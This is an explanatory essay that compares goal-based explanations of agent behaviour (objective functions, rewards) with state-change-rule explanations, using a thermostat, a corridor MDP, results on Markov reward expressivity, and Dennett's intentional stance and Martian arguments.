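# Must agent behaviour be explained by an objective function? Goals, choice and state-change rules

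## Two kinds of explanation and the question between them

Philosophers and decision theorists often call a system an agent when its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of goals. A common way to make this exact is to use an objective function. The theorist writes down a quantity, such as profit, offspring or reward, and derives what the system does from the assumption that it maximises that quantity. Another kind of explanation describes the system's internal state, how each input changes that state, and what the system does in each state, without any quantity to be maximised. Philosophers of mind have argued since at least the 1970s about whether explanations by goals add anything to explanations by mechanism, and several papers from 2025 state the question mathematically.

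In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett compares the two kinds of explanation using a household thermostat. We can describe the thermostat with a rule, which is that its switch closes when the device cools to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it warms to 70. We can also describe it with a goal, by saying that it acts to keep the room near 68.

Both fit a working thermostat, and each leaves out something that the other contains. The rule has two temperatures and a switch in it. It has no room, no heater and no 68, and from the rule alone nobody could tell whether closing the switch warms the house or cools it. The goal has the room and the 68 but no switch, and nobody could work out from it that the heater stays off until the temperature reaches 66. (A thermostat with thresholds at 67 and 69 would fit the same goal.)

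### The thermostat as a state-change rule

Comparing the two descriptions requires a neutral account of the behaviour they both explain. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) starts from a system with a finite set of inputs $S$ and a finite set of outputs $A$, running in discrete time steps. The system's policy gives the probability of each output after any possible history of inputs and outputs. The only restriction is that an output cannot depend on later inputs. Because a policy covers histories that never happen, no finite record of behaviour can determine it. It also does not describe the system's internal workings. For the thermostat, the inputs are temperature readings in whole degrees, the outputs are "heater on" and "heater off", and the policy is an infinite table with one row for each possible sequence of readings.

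A state-change rule generates this table from something inside the system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a Moore machine, a standard object from the theory of computation. It consists of a set of states $X$, an output function $r: X \to A$ that gives the action in each state, and an update function $u: X \times S \to X$ that gives the next state from the present state and the latest input. On each step the system acts, then reads its sensor and changes state. Bennett's thermostat needs two states, the two positions of the switch:

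$$r(\text{closed}) = \text{on}, \qquad r(\text{open}) = \text{off}$$

$$u(x,s) = \begin{cases} \text{closed} & \text{if } s \le 66 \\ \text{open} & \text{if } s \ge 70 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the temperature is between the thresholds, the "otherwise" line leaves the switch where it was, so a reading of 68 has no fixed response. If the switch starts open and the readings are 68, 66, 68, 70 and 68, the heater is off after the first 68, on after the second and off after the third. A rule that chose an action from the present temperature alone could not reproduce this, because the response also depends on the switch position, which works as one bit of memory.

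Different state-change rules can produce the same policy. For example, splitting "open" into two states that behave alike changes the rule but not the table. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) notes this kind of redundancy for finite-state machines in general. So a state-change rule adds a hypothesis about the system's interior that behaviour alone cannot confirm. For systems that behave randomly, the paper replaces the functions with probabilities: a distribution over starting states, a probability for each output in each state, and a probability for each next state given the present state and the input.

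### The thermostat as a maximiser

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces its subject with a thermostat too. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The textbook's thermostat has a target of 70 degrees and earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Moving the target to 68 gives an objective function for Bennett's device: one point for each step when the room is between 66 and 70.

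An objective function by itself implies no behaviour. It needs an environment model, an account of how actions lead to outcomes. Virgo and colleagues write the environment as a second machine, with its own states $Y$ and a single function $e: Y \times A \to Y \times S$. The function takes the state of the surroundings and the system's action, and returns the new state of the surroundings and the next sensor reading. Suppose that the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on, cools by one degree with it off, and that the sensor reads the room exactly. Then

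$$e(y, \text{on}) = (y+1,\; y+1), \qquad e(y, \text{off}) = (y-1,\; y-1).$$

The last ingredient is a principle of selection, which here is to follow a policy with the highest average number of points per step. Such a policy is called optimal for the given objective function and environment model.

Most of the behaviour now follows. At 66 the heater has to be on, since another step of cooling would lose a point, and at 70 it has to be off. In between, either action earns the same point. Bennett's thermostat is therefore optimal, but so is one with thresholds at 67 and 69. To favour Bennett's device, the theorist has to add a term, such as a penalty of a tenth of a point each time the switch flips. With thresholds at 66 and 70, the switch flips every four steps and the average is 0.975 points per step. With thresholds at 67 and 69, it flips every two steps and the average drops to 0.95. It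 is sensible to penalise wear on the switch, but the theorist added the term to match behaviour already known, and the freedom to do so will matter later.

An explanation in the choice-theoretic format names the options, a ranking of them and a principle of selection, and derives the behaviour from these. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) sets out a more general economic model of choice, which consists of a space of alternatives, a set of states, a map from each state to the options available there, and a class of functions that pick from the available options. These functions only record choices, and a ranking and a principle of selection are needed to explain those choices.

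*Choice and Market Design* also points out that when the same state comes with two different choices, the description of the state is probably incomplete. The missing information may be in the environment or inside the chooser. For the thermostat at 68 degrees, it is the position of the switch, so the choice-theoretic description needs the same internal bit as the rule.

### Where the two descriptions come apart

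The most obvious difference is that the rule leaves out the surroundings. It gives the thermostat's response to every reading, but not the source of the readings. If the switch is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the rule for the switch stays true, but the goal of 68 degrees, together with a correct model of the new room, now requires the reverse behaviour. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) observes that the same control mechanism, with other input and output devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

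Both approaches need a model of the environment to predict the room as well as the thermostat, and Virgo and colleagues join their two machines into one coupled system to do this. But the rule gives the thermostat's responses without a model of the room, whereas the objective function can't predict them without one. McGregor and colleagues combine the goal and the environment into a single object, which they call a teleo-environment. It supplies the system's inputs and also produces a success signal that the system never observes, and the goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. This environment is the one the theorist attributes to the system, and it need not resemble the real one.

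The two descriptions also differ in direction. The update function goes from the present state and input to the next state, while the objective-function account explains present behaviour by a later result. On that account, the heater comes on at 66 because the room would otherwise be at 65 one step later. The environment model predicts this result, so the future does not have to act on the past. Bennett takes this structure to be the core of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. On his view, a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. He uses this to reject an example from the philosopher Ned Block, a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another. Block described the nickel state as a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. Bennett replies that the machine only has states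 and a rule for changing them, and that nothing about it amounts to its doing what it "thinks" will bring it a nickel.

Explanation by goals also allows for mistakes by the system, which explanation by an exact rule does not. Suppose a lamp under the thermostat on a cold day makes the sensor read 75, so the switch opens and the room cools to 55. The device has followed its rule, because the reading was above 70 and the switch opened, but it has failed to meet its goal. In terms of belief and desire, its desire is unchanged and its belief about the room is false. If the switch sticks instead, the old rule is false of the device, and the exact rule is now a different one that includes the sticking. The mistake then belongs to the person who wrote down the old rule.

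Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks a theory of animal minds should allow for the possibility of error from the start. An animal that catches flies will sometimes catch a piece of windblown bark instead. Bennett compares each episode with similar environments in which the same movement would bring food, so an animal that catches bark can still count as hunting flies.

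This advantage disappears if the theorist infers the goal from the behaviour being explained. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees. If we say its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, it never fails. An objective function leaves room for mistakes only if something else determines it, such as the designer's intention or the system's behaviour on other occasions.

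### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three strategies for predicting a system such as a chess computer. A predictor who takes the physical stance works from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle for a chess computer but would be "a pointless and herculean labor", though it is the only stance from which anyone can predict a breakdown. A predictor who takes the design stance assumes that each part performs its function, and follows the program to predict the move. A predictor who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational agent and expects it to make the best move given its goals, the rules and its information.

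*True Believers* sets out the intentional stance as a procedure for predicting behaviour. The predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett is willing, "going along with the gag", to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. He thinks we are free to choose whether to take the stance, but that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact.

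State-change rules do not all belong to one stance. McGregor and colleagues relate the physical stance to machines with internal states. But the two-state description of the thermostat above leaves out the metal, the current and the laws of physics, and it holds only while the device works. It looks more like a design-stance description without the purpose. A rule over the positions of all the thermostat's molecules would also be a state-change rule, but it would belong to the physical stance.

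But an objective function is only one way to make the intentional stance precise. Dennett's method uses beliefs, desires and a presumption of rationality, but no numbers. Virgo and colleagues also do without numbers, replacing the objective function with a "good set" of states that an observer counts as acceptable. A system regulates successfully if, from some starting point, it never leaves that set. Bennett's thermostat does this in the one-degree room. If the room starts at 68 with the switch open, its temperature cycles between 66 and 70 for ever. The beliefs don't need probabilities either. An observer can read a closed switch as the belief that the room is between 66 and 69, and an open switch as the belief that it is between 67 and 70. Both attributions stay true throughout the cycle.

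*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) is more general still. It models a goal as a function that takes the whole decision situation, the map from every choice to its outcome, and returns the outcomes that count as good. Taking the maximum is one such function. Goals can also depend on context, and the paper is partly motivated by what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, settling for an option that is good enough. So even if science can do without objective functions, it may still need goals.

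### Available, indispensable, better

The question of whether agent behaviour must be explained by an objective function combines three separate questions: whether such an explanation is always available, whether it is ever necessary, and when it is better than the alternative.

It is easy to find a goal that explains an agent's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that every policy is optimal for some goal in some assumed environment, and Dennett had made the point informally with the example of a lectern. If we credit the lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to remain there, then it does what a rational agent would do by staying put. Dennett objects that this explanation yields no prediction we could not already make.

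Indispensability is a much stronger claim. Bennett asks why anyone should prefer an explanation by thoughts and wants when chemical explanations go deeper and allow more precision. One possible answer is that some movements have no chemical explanation, but he says nobody now believes this. Another is that the chemical explanation is often unknown, so people settle for one by thoughts and wants. A third is that the choice needs no justification.

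Bennett answers that goals group together episodes that nothing else unites, as when an animal goes after food by running, digging or climbing, on cues of sight, smell or sound. A thermostat fails this test because a single mechanism covers every case that the goal covers, so Bennett concludes that the goal description of a thermostat is false, however stimulating. Dennett thinks goals are needed to capture patterns that a perfect physicist could overlook. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that the intentional stance may be necessary for explaining AI systems, and that a correct low-level description does not make a description in terms of agency incorrect. The claim about correctness is easy to accept, but it does not show that the intentional stance is necessary, because two descriptions can both be correct when one would have been enough.

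Whether an explanation is available or strictly needed does not determine how good it is. The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot whose program finds things that appear blue and shoots them with a laser. According to the essay, the robot is "not maximizing or minimizing anything", and a function with a special exception for holograms would be overfitting a curve. The overfitting objection concerns the quality of the explanation, so it holds even if such a function exists. McGregor and colleagues state that their framework does not rank attributions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness indicates only the fit between a formal model and a system.

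Social scientists have the same dispute about people. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) claims to explain the same data as rational-choice theories more parsimoniously, using pattern completion instead of maximisation. Explanations can also be judged by how well they predict behaviour after circumstances change, and this standard may favour a different explanation than parsimony does. The purpose of the explanation matters too. An engineer replacing the thermostat's switch needs to know that it switches at 66 and 70, and the goal of 68 doesn't help with that job.

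## Translating rules into objectives and objectives into rules

An objective function and an environment model together imply a policy, though finding it can take a long calculation. Conversely, anyone who knows a deterministic rule can write down, in one line, an objective that the rule maximises. Because this is so easy, we learn little about a system from the mere fact that some objective fits its behaviour.

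### From an objective to a rule

Consider a system in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a goal in cell 4. It can step left or right, but a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. It earns one point for stepping into cell 4, where the run ends, and nothing for any other step. Each step of delay multiplies the point's value by 0.9. Without this discount, a system that wandered before reaching the goal would score as well as one that went straight there.

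The standard way to find the optimal policy is to work backwards from the goal. Let $V(s)$ be the largest discounted total that the system can still earn from cell $s$. Then

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + 0.9\, V(s') \,\right],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the number of points for taking action $a$ in cell $s$, and $s'$ is the cell that the action leads to. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In cell 4 the run is over, so $V(4)=0$. From cell 3 a step right earns the point at once, and no plan can do better, so $V(3)=1$. From cell 2 the system can be in cell 3 one step later, which gives $V(2)=0.9$, and in the same way $V(1)=0.81$. Comparing the two actions in each cell confirms these values:

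| Cell | Total if the next step is right | Total if the next step is left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |

Stepping right is strictly better everywhere, so the rule is "step right", and a machine with a single internal state can follow it.

That took three comparisons, one for each cell before the goal, but the work grows with the number of states. Suppose the corridor also contains thirty switches, and reaching the goal earns a reward only when all of them are off. This adds one clause to the objective but raises the number of states from 4 to $4 \times 2^{30}$, or about 4.3 billion. A person would spot a shortcut here. No shortcut is known for chess, which has far more positions than any computer could list, even though its objective takes only three words to state (checkmate the opponent).

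The calculation also gets harder when the system can't observe the state of its surroundings. It then has to act on probabilities, and $V$ needs a value for every possible probability distribution over the hidden states. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) works through a 1970s example by E. J. Sondik. The example has two hidden states, two actions and two sensor readings, and apart from the discount the objective consists of four numbers, one for each pair of hidden state and action. The optimal rule keeps a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which an observer can interpret as the probability of the first hidden state. The system takes action 1 while $m$ is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, and each reading updates $m$ by Bayes's rule. If $m$ is 0, for example, the system takes action 1, a reading of 1 then moves $m$ to 0.25, and the next action is 2. The result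 is a state-change rule whose threshold of 0.1188 can't be guessed by looking at the objective.

Some objectives have no optimal policy. One example is a game that gives a score of $1 - 1/n$ for stopping at step $n$ and 0 for never stopping. Stopping one step later always gives a higher score, but a system that always waits gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, assign utilities to whole histories of interaction and prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility. The stopping game fails this condition because, however long the system has waited, its score can still end up at 0 or close to 1.

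### From a rule to an objective

The reverse translation needs no calculation. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, and for each history $h$ of readings and actions let

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A system that follows $\pi$ scores 1 whatever its surroundings do, and no system can score more. If every reading always has some chance of occurring, a policy that departs from $\pi$ anywhere has some chance of scoring 0, so $\pi$ is uniquely optimal. The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* uses this construction against the saying that humans execute adaptations instead of maximising utility. A system that executes adaptations also maximises its adherence to them.

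A policy that depends only on the present state can also be translated into a reward for each step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) defines this reward as +1 when the action matches the policy and −1 when it doesn't. In the corridor, every step right earns +1 and every step left earns −1. With the same discount as before, the optimal policy is again to step right, although the new reward does not refer to cell 4.

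A reward that depends only on the temperature and the action cannot reproduce the behaviour of Bennett's thermostat, because what the thermostat does at 68 degrees depends on the position of its switch. A utility over histories can account for the switch, since its starting position and the earlier temperature readings determine its current position.

The function $u$ explains nothing beyond the rule $\pi$, because it contains the entire rule. To find out which action $u$ favours, one first has to work out which action $\pi$ prescribes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) similarly object that defining goals by behaviour reduces the computation in intelligence to executing the policy that defines the goal, or putting that policy in another form.

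The construction also loses the dependence on the environment that distinguished goals from rules. If an air conditioner replaced the heater, a thermostat with the goal of 68 degrees would reverse its behaviour, but one that maximised $u$ would behave exactly as before.

### Which policies a goal can single out

McGregor and colleagues prove more general results that also cover systems that behave randomly. In their teleo-environments, the goal is for the hidden success signal to occur at least once. They show that every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, and that a policy is *uniquely* optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic.

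The proof that an interpretation always exists is very short. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, success never occurs, so every policy has a success probability of zero. Since no policy does better than any other, all of them are optimal. This is why McGregor and colleagues describe the interpretation that every system has as "possibly trivial".

To see why a random policy can't be uniquely optimal, take a thermostat that turns the heater on with probability 0.7 after some particular history. It behaves exactly like a device drawn by lot from two others. One always turns the heater on after that history and has a 0.7 chance of being drawn, the other always leaves it off, and they are otherwise identical to the thermostat. If $S$ is the probability of success, then

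$$S(\pi) = 0.7\, S(\pi_{\text{on}}) + 0.3\, S(\pi_{\text{off}}).$$

An average can't be greater than both the numbers it averages, so at least one of the devices does as well as the thermostat or better. Because that device's policy is different, the thermostat's policy is not uniquely optimal.

McGregor and colleagues construct an environment that tests a given deterministic policy. On each step, the environment picks a reading at random, with equal chances. As long as every action so far has matched the policy, each step brings success with probability 3/4. After the first mismatch, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy goes $n$ steps without success with probability $(1/4)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so it is certain to succeed eventually.

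Any other policy has some chance of failing permanently. Suppose there are 16 possible readings, and a rival policy departs from the original only after one particular pair of readings. The chance that this pair comes up, with no success on either step, is $(1/16 \times 1/4)^2 = 1/4096$. The step on which the rival departs also has a 1/4 chance of bringing no success, so the rival fails with probability at least 1/16,384. Even this small probability makes the original policy uniquely optimal.

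The random readings and the 3/4 probability both help keep the optimal policy unique. If some reading could never occur, a policy could respond to it in any way without doing worse. If success were ever certain, the system could do anything afterwards. McGregor and colleagues prove that, for any system with at least two actions, an environment with a uniquely optimal policy must avoid both situations along that policy's path. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4.

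The testing environment is the history-matching utility in another form. It attributes to the system the belief that acting in any other way would end all hope of success, and the authors suspect that such an attribution is rarely if ever useful. They nevertheless call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Unique optimality for a goal guarantees only that behaviour is deterministic, as a clock's is, so it gives researchers no special feature by which to recognise agents. This does not rule out behavioural tests for agency, because a test could distinguish between contrived and natural environments, which the theorem does not.

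For random systems, the theorem shows a difference between the two kinds of explanation. A state-change rule can include the probability of 0.7. An objective that makes the 0.7 policy optimal must give "on" and "off" equal value at that point, because otherwise the system would do better by always choosing one of them. The same objective would therefore fit a probability of 0.3 equally well, so it allows the behaviour but does not imply it.

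This changes if the system has limited memory. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the problem of the absent-minded driver in 1997. In McGregor and colleagues' version, a motorway has infinitely many identical exits and the driver wants to turn off at the second. The driver has no memory, so can't tell whether any exits have gone by. The driver can only choose a probability $p$ of carrying on, the same at every exit. Success requires carrying on once and then turning off, which has probability $p(1-p)$. Always carrying on and always turning off both score 0. The only optimal choice is $p = 1/2$, which succeeds a quarter of the time. With one bit of memory, the driver could succeed every time.

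The averaging argument fails here because it relies on policies that the driver can't follow. Tossing a fresh coin at every exit is equivalent to a lottery over plans, including the plan "carry on, then turn off", which requires memory. The driver can follow only two deterministic policies, always carrying on and always turning off, and a lottery over those two never succeeds.

So an objective can imply random behaviour, but only in combination with a limit on what the system can remember. That limit is information about the system's interior, which is normally what a state-change rule provides. (The beliefs that an observer would attribute to the driver also fail to update consistently from one exit to the next.)

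### One policy, many objectives

Every policy is optimal under more than one objective. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, because they all receive the same total reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had to exclude this reward in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where they search for rewards that put policies in a desired order. The zero reward satisfies every condition that one policy be "at least as good as" another, so they require better policies to have a higher value by a minimum margin.

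Insisting on a uniquely optimal policy also excludes the zero reward, but it leaves infinitely many others. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing, for instance. A less obvious method is reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. The theorist picks any function $\Phi$ on the states, with value zero where a run ends, and replaces the reward $r$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

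$$r'(s,s') = r(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, 0.9 in the corridor. Along any path, the amount added on entering a state cancels against the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, and this is the same for every policy.

Let $\Phi$ be 10 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. Entering cell 2 now earns 9 points, leaving it in either direction loses 10, and stepping from cell 3 into the goal still earns 1. The walk from cell 1 to the goal is worth $9 - 0.9 \times 10 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$, as before, and stepping right is still the unique best action in every cell. But someone inferring the system's goal from the new rewards would probably conclude that it is to enter cell 2 and avoid leaving.

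McGregor and colleagues note that the environments that single out a given policy can also be "of very different character". Classical theorems that derive utilities from preferences leave much less freedom. Bowling and colleagues obtain a reward that is unique except for its scale, but they start from a complete ranking of gambles over histories. Such a ranking contains far more information than a policy, which shows only what ranks first and not how the rest are ordered.

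### What the objective may range over

The history-matching construction works because the objective can take the whole past into account. With a narrower range, it is possible for an objective function to fail to fit. Take a system that moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, although from each state it could have moved to either of the other two. Suppose the reward depends only on which state the system is in. Let $V$ be the best total available from each state, including the reward for being there. At A, the system has to do strictly better by moving to B than to C, and the same reasoning applies at B and at C:

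$$V(B) > V(C), \qquad V(C) > V(A), \qquad V(A) > V(B).$$

No three numbers satisfy all of these conditions, so no reward on states makes the cycle uniquely optimal. If ties are allowed, the three values must be equal, which forces the three rewards to be equal. So only constant rewards on states make the cycle optimal, and they make every other policy optimal too.

A reward on transitions solves the problem. It gives one point for each of the moves A to B, B to C and C to A, and nothing for any other move. With a discount factor of 0.9, going round the cycle for ever is worth 10 points, and a single wrong move at the start lowers this to 9.

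A commenter on *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* used the same cycle to argue that some behaviour fits no utility function. The essay's author replied that a utility function over histories fits it easily. The author is right, and the commenter's claim holds only for utility functions over states. The commenter made a better point about evidence. Suppose an observer has seen the system go from A to B to C to A and fits a utility function to that record. The record doesn't determine whether the function should rank a next move to B above a next move to C, so the fit alone predicts nothing, and the prediction comes from the rule the observer has guessed.

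A theorist can get around even the restriction to states by redefining the states. If "in B, having come from A" counts as a state, there are six states instead of three, and a reward on states can do everything that a reward on transitions did before. So the claim that no reward on states will work is meaningful only for a fixed list of states.

The range of the objective also matters when a system keeps its rule while its environment changes. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same states and actions. In one, action 1 keeps the system where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state; in the other, the effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. A system that does this ends up staying in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second. A reward for being in state 1 therefore expresses the task in the first environment,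 but the second needs the opposite reward, so no single reward on states works for both.

The same problem arises with the thermostat switch that controls a heater in one house and an air conditioner in the other. If we define its objective over temperatures, we have to assign the same switch opposite goals in the two houses. An objective defined over actions covers both houses, but it only repeats the rule.

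### What Markov rewards cannot express

Most work on reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The rewards in the corridor and the reward on transitions in the cycle are both Markov. If a system follows a single deterministic policy that depends only on the present state, the matching reward of +1 and −1 is also Markov and fits the policy. Markov rewards can fall short when a task allows several policies, or when the right action depends on the past.

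Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the task is always to move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. Suppose a Markov reward makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal. Then left and up are both optimal actions in every cell, so a policy that mixes them is also optimal, even though the task forbids it. A Markov reward can't make the value of an action in one cell depend on the action chosen in another.

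They prove that such failures exist for three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. To see how common the failures are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no fitting reward. The share with a fitting reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

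A linear program can find a reward, or show that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them by a single action. For rankings of policies, the problem becomes NP-hard if the reward is limited to finitely many values, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

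Bowling and colleagues determine exactly when a Markov reward exists. They examine the reward hypothesis of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, according to which everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, there is a utility function $u$ over histories whose expected value represents them. The hypothesis then holds trivially, because the reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ can be whatever utility that step adds:

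$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

But this reward may depend on the entire past. For a Markov reward, the preferences have to satisfy a fifth axiom, which the authors call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$, somewhere from 0 to 1. Utilities then follow the recursion

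$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

which is the Bellman equation without the choice of action. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms together are necessary and sufficient, and they provide a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

The fifth axiom explains the failure in the grid. In this task, another step left is better than a step up if the previous step was left, but up is better than left if the previous step was up. Because $\gamma$ is never negative, it can shrink or erase a preference but can't reverse it, so no choice of $\gamma$ allows the earlier step to decide which later step is better.

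Risk aversion causes the same problem. Suppose a system first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its objective is the average total minus k times the variance of the total, with k greater than 2, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what the coin gave, so that the total is always 1. The best choice therefore depends on a reward the system has already received. A Markov reward can produce this policy only if the description of the state includes the result of the toss.

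Other tasks violate one of the original four axioms. For example, someone might care more about the smallest reduction in fire risk than about any amount of comfort. This violates the axiom of continuity, because no gamble involving the extra risk would be exactly as good as a safe but chilly room. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, characterise the preferences of this kind that need a reward with two components, where the second only breaks ties in the first. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that a reward function can't encode a goal that involves incomparable values. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does.

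These results show that some goals don't fit a particular format. None of them describes a deterministic system that has no objective function, and a theorist can always move to a wider format, though this can make the behaviour harder to calculate. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that much of the interest in Markov rewards has had little to do with what they can express. They suit dynamic programming, the backward calculation used in the corridor. That calculation needs only one value per cell with a Markov reward, however long the run, but may need one value per history with a utility over histories. Twenty steps, each to the left or right, give more than a million histories. An objective over histories can fit any deterministic rule, but working out the behaviour from it may be hopeless for anyone who doesn't already know the rule.

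## The case that some behaviour cannot be explained without goals

Any deterministic rule maximises some objective, so the fact that behaviour can be explained by a goal is no reason to explain it that way. Defenders of goals have to show that someone who never mentioned them would miss something. That person might fail to predict some events, or might predict every event but miss a generalisation about what some of them have in common. The best-known arguments for goals look stronger than they are if we don't distinguish these two failures.

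### Dennett's Martians

Dennett starts from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians are so intelligent that people are to them what thermostats are to engineers. By following every particle on Wall Street, they can work out days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without ever attributing a belief or a desire to a broker. If people count as believers only because nobody can predict them in any other way, they are believers for each other but not for the Martians.

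Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vibrations of the vocal cords. The market would have carried on just the same if the broker had moved and spoken in any of indefinitely many other ways, or if another person had placed the order. Dennett compares Martians who don't realise this to someone who has not grasped that various devices can go into a spark-plug socket without changing how the engine runs.

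Dennett grants that the Martians can predict everything, so the argument does not depend on a prediction they would miss. They could even discover the pattern by repeating their calculation with different finger movements and finding that the market does the same thing each time. It's also unclear that the pattern has much to do with goals. Spark plugs form a class because of what they do in an engine, and nobody thinks they have goals. Similarly, a state-change rule for the stock exchange could treat all these phone calls as a single input, "order for 500 shares", and specify how that input changes the list of orders. The example shows that a description in terms of particles is too detailed to express the generalisation, but a coarser description need not mention what the broker wants.

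Dennett's next example comes closer to showing a prediction that would be lost without goals. A Martian and an Earthling hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call. They learn that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among many other things, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian because the Earthling knew nothing about the junction.

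Given only the phone call and their general knowledge, the Earthling could still make the prediction but the Martian could not. Dennett makes a similar point about a US Secretary of State who announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Anyone can foresee the cabinet meeting, news conference, editorials and letters to the editors that would follow. Dennett thinks no practical extension of physics or biology could predict this sequence.

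McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, answer the telephone example with one about a rolling rock. An Earthling looks at a rugged slope, sees nothing the rock could get stuck on, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only simulate the rock's path step by step would find this prediction just as miraculous. The Martian is puzzled because it can't predict an outcome without predicting the path to it, and this limitation would matter even in a world without agents.

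Dennett notices a flaw in his own story. The Martian is competing with the Earthling, and therefore already treats the Earthling as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. He concludes that any beings who observe, theorise and communicate have to take the intentional stance towards themselves. When he gave the paper in Oxford, a member of the audience suggested that the Martian could predict the Earthling's announcement by physics. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the facts about the car had produced a true sentence about it. Even if Dennett is right, it only follows that the Martians have the concepts of belief and desire, and they might still not need those concepts to explain a stockbroker's behaviour.

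### Patterns as efficient descriptions

The reply to Nozick depends on a difference between real patterns and ones an observer merely imagines. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines this difference using six pictures. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to form bars. A computer has added random noise, from very little in one picture to so much in another that the bars disappear.

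It takes 900 bits to transmit such a picture dot by dot. If only nine dots break the rule "ten black, ten white", it takes far fewer bits to send the rule and a list of the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each. With a quarter of the dots wrong, listing the exceptions would take more than 2,000 bits, but a better code can use the fact that most dots are right to send the picture in about 730. When half the dots are wrong at random, no code does better on average than sending every dot. On Dennett's criterion, data contain a pattern if some description of them is more efficient than listing them in full, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so the pattern in human behaviour would exist even if no Martian ever looked for it.

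Dennett says the system of description has to be general, which rules out naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter. There are $2^{900}$ possible pictures of this size, so a system that names each one needs 900-bit names.

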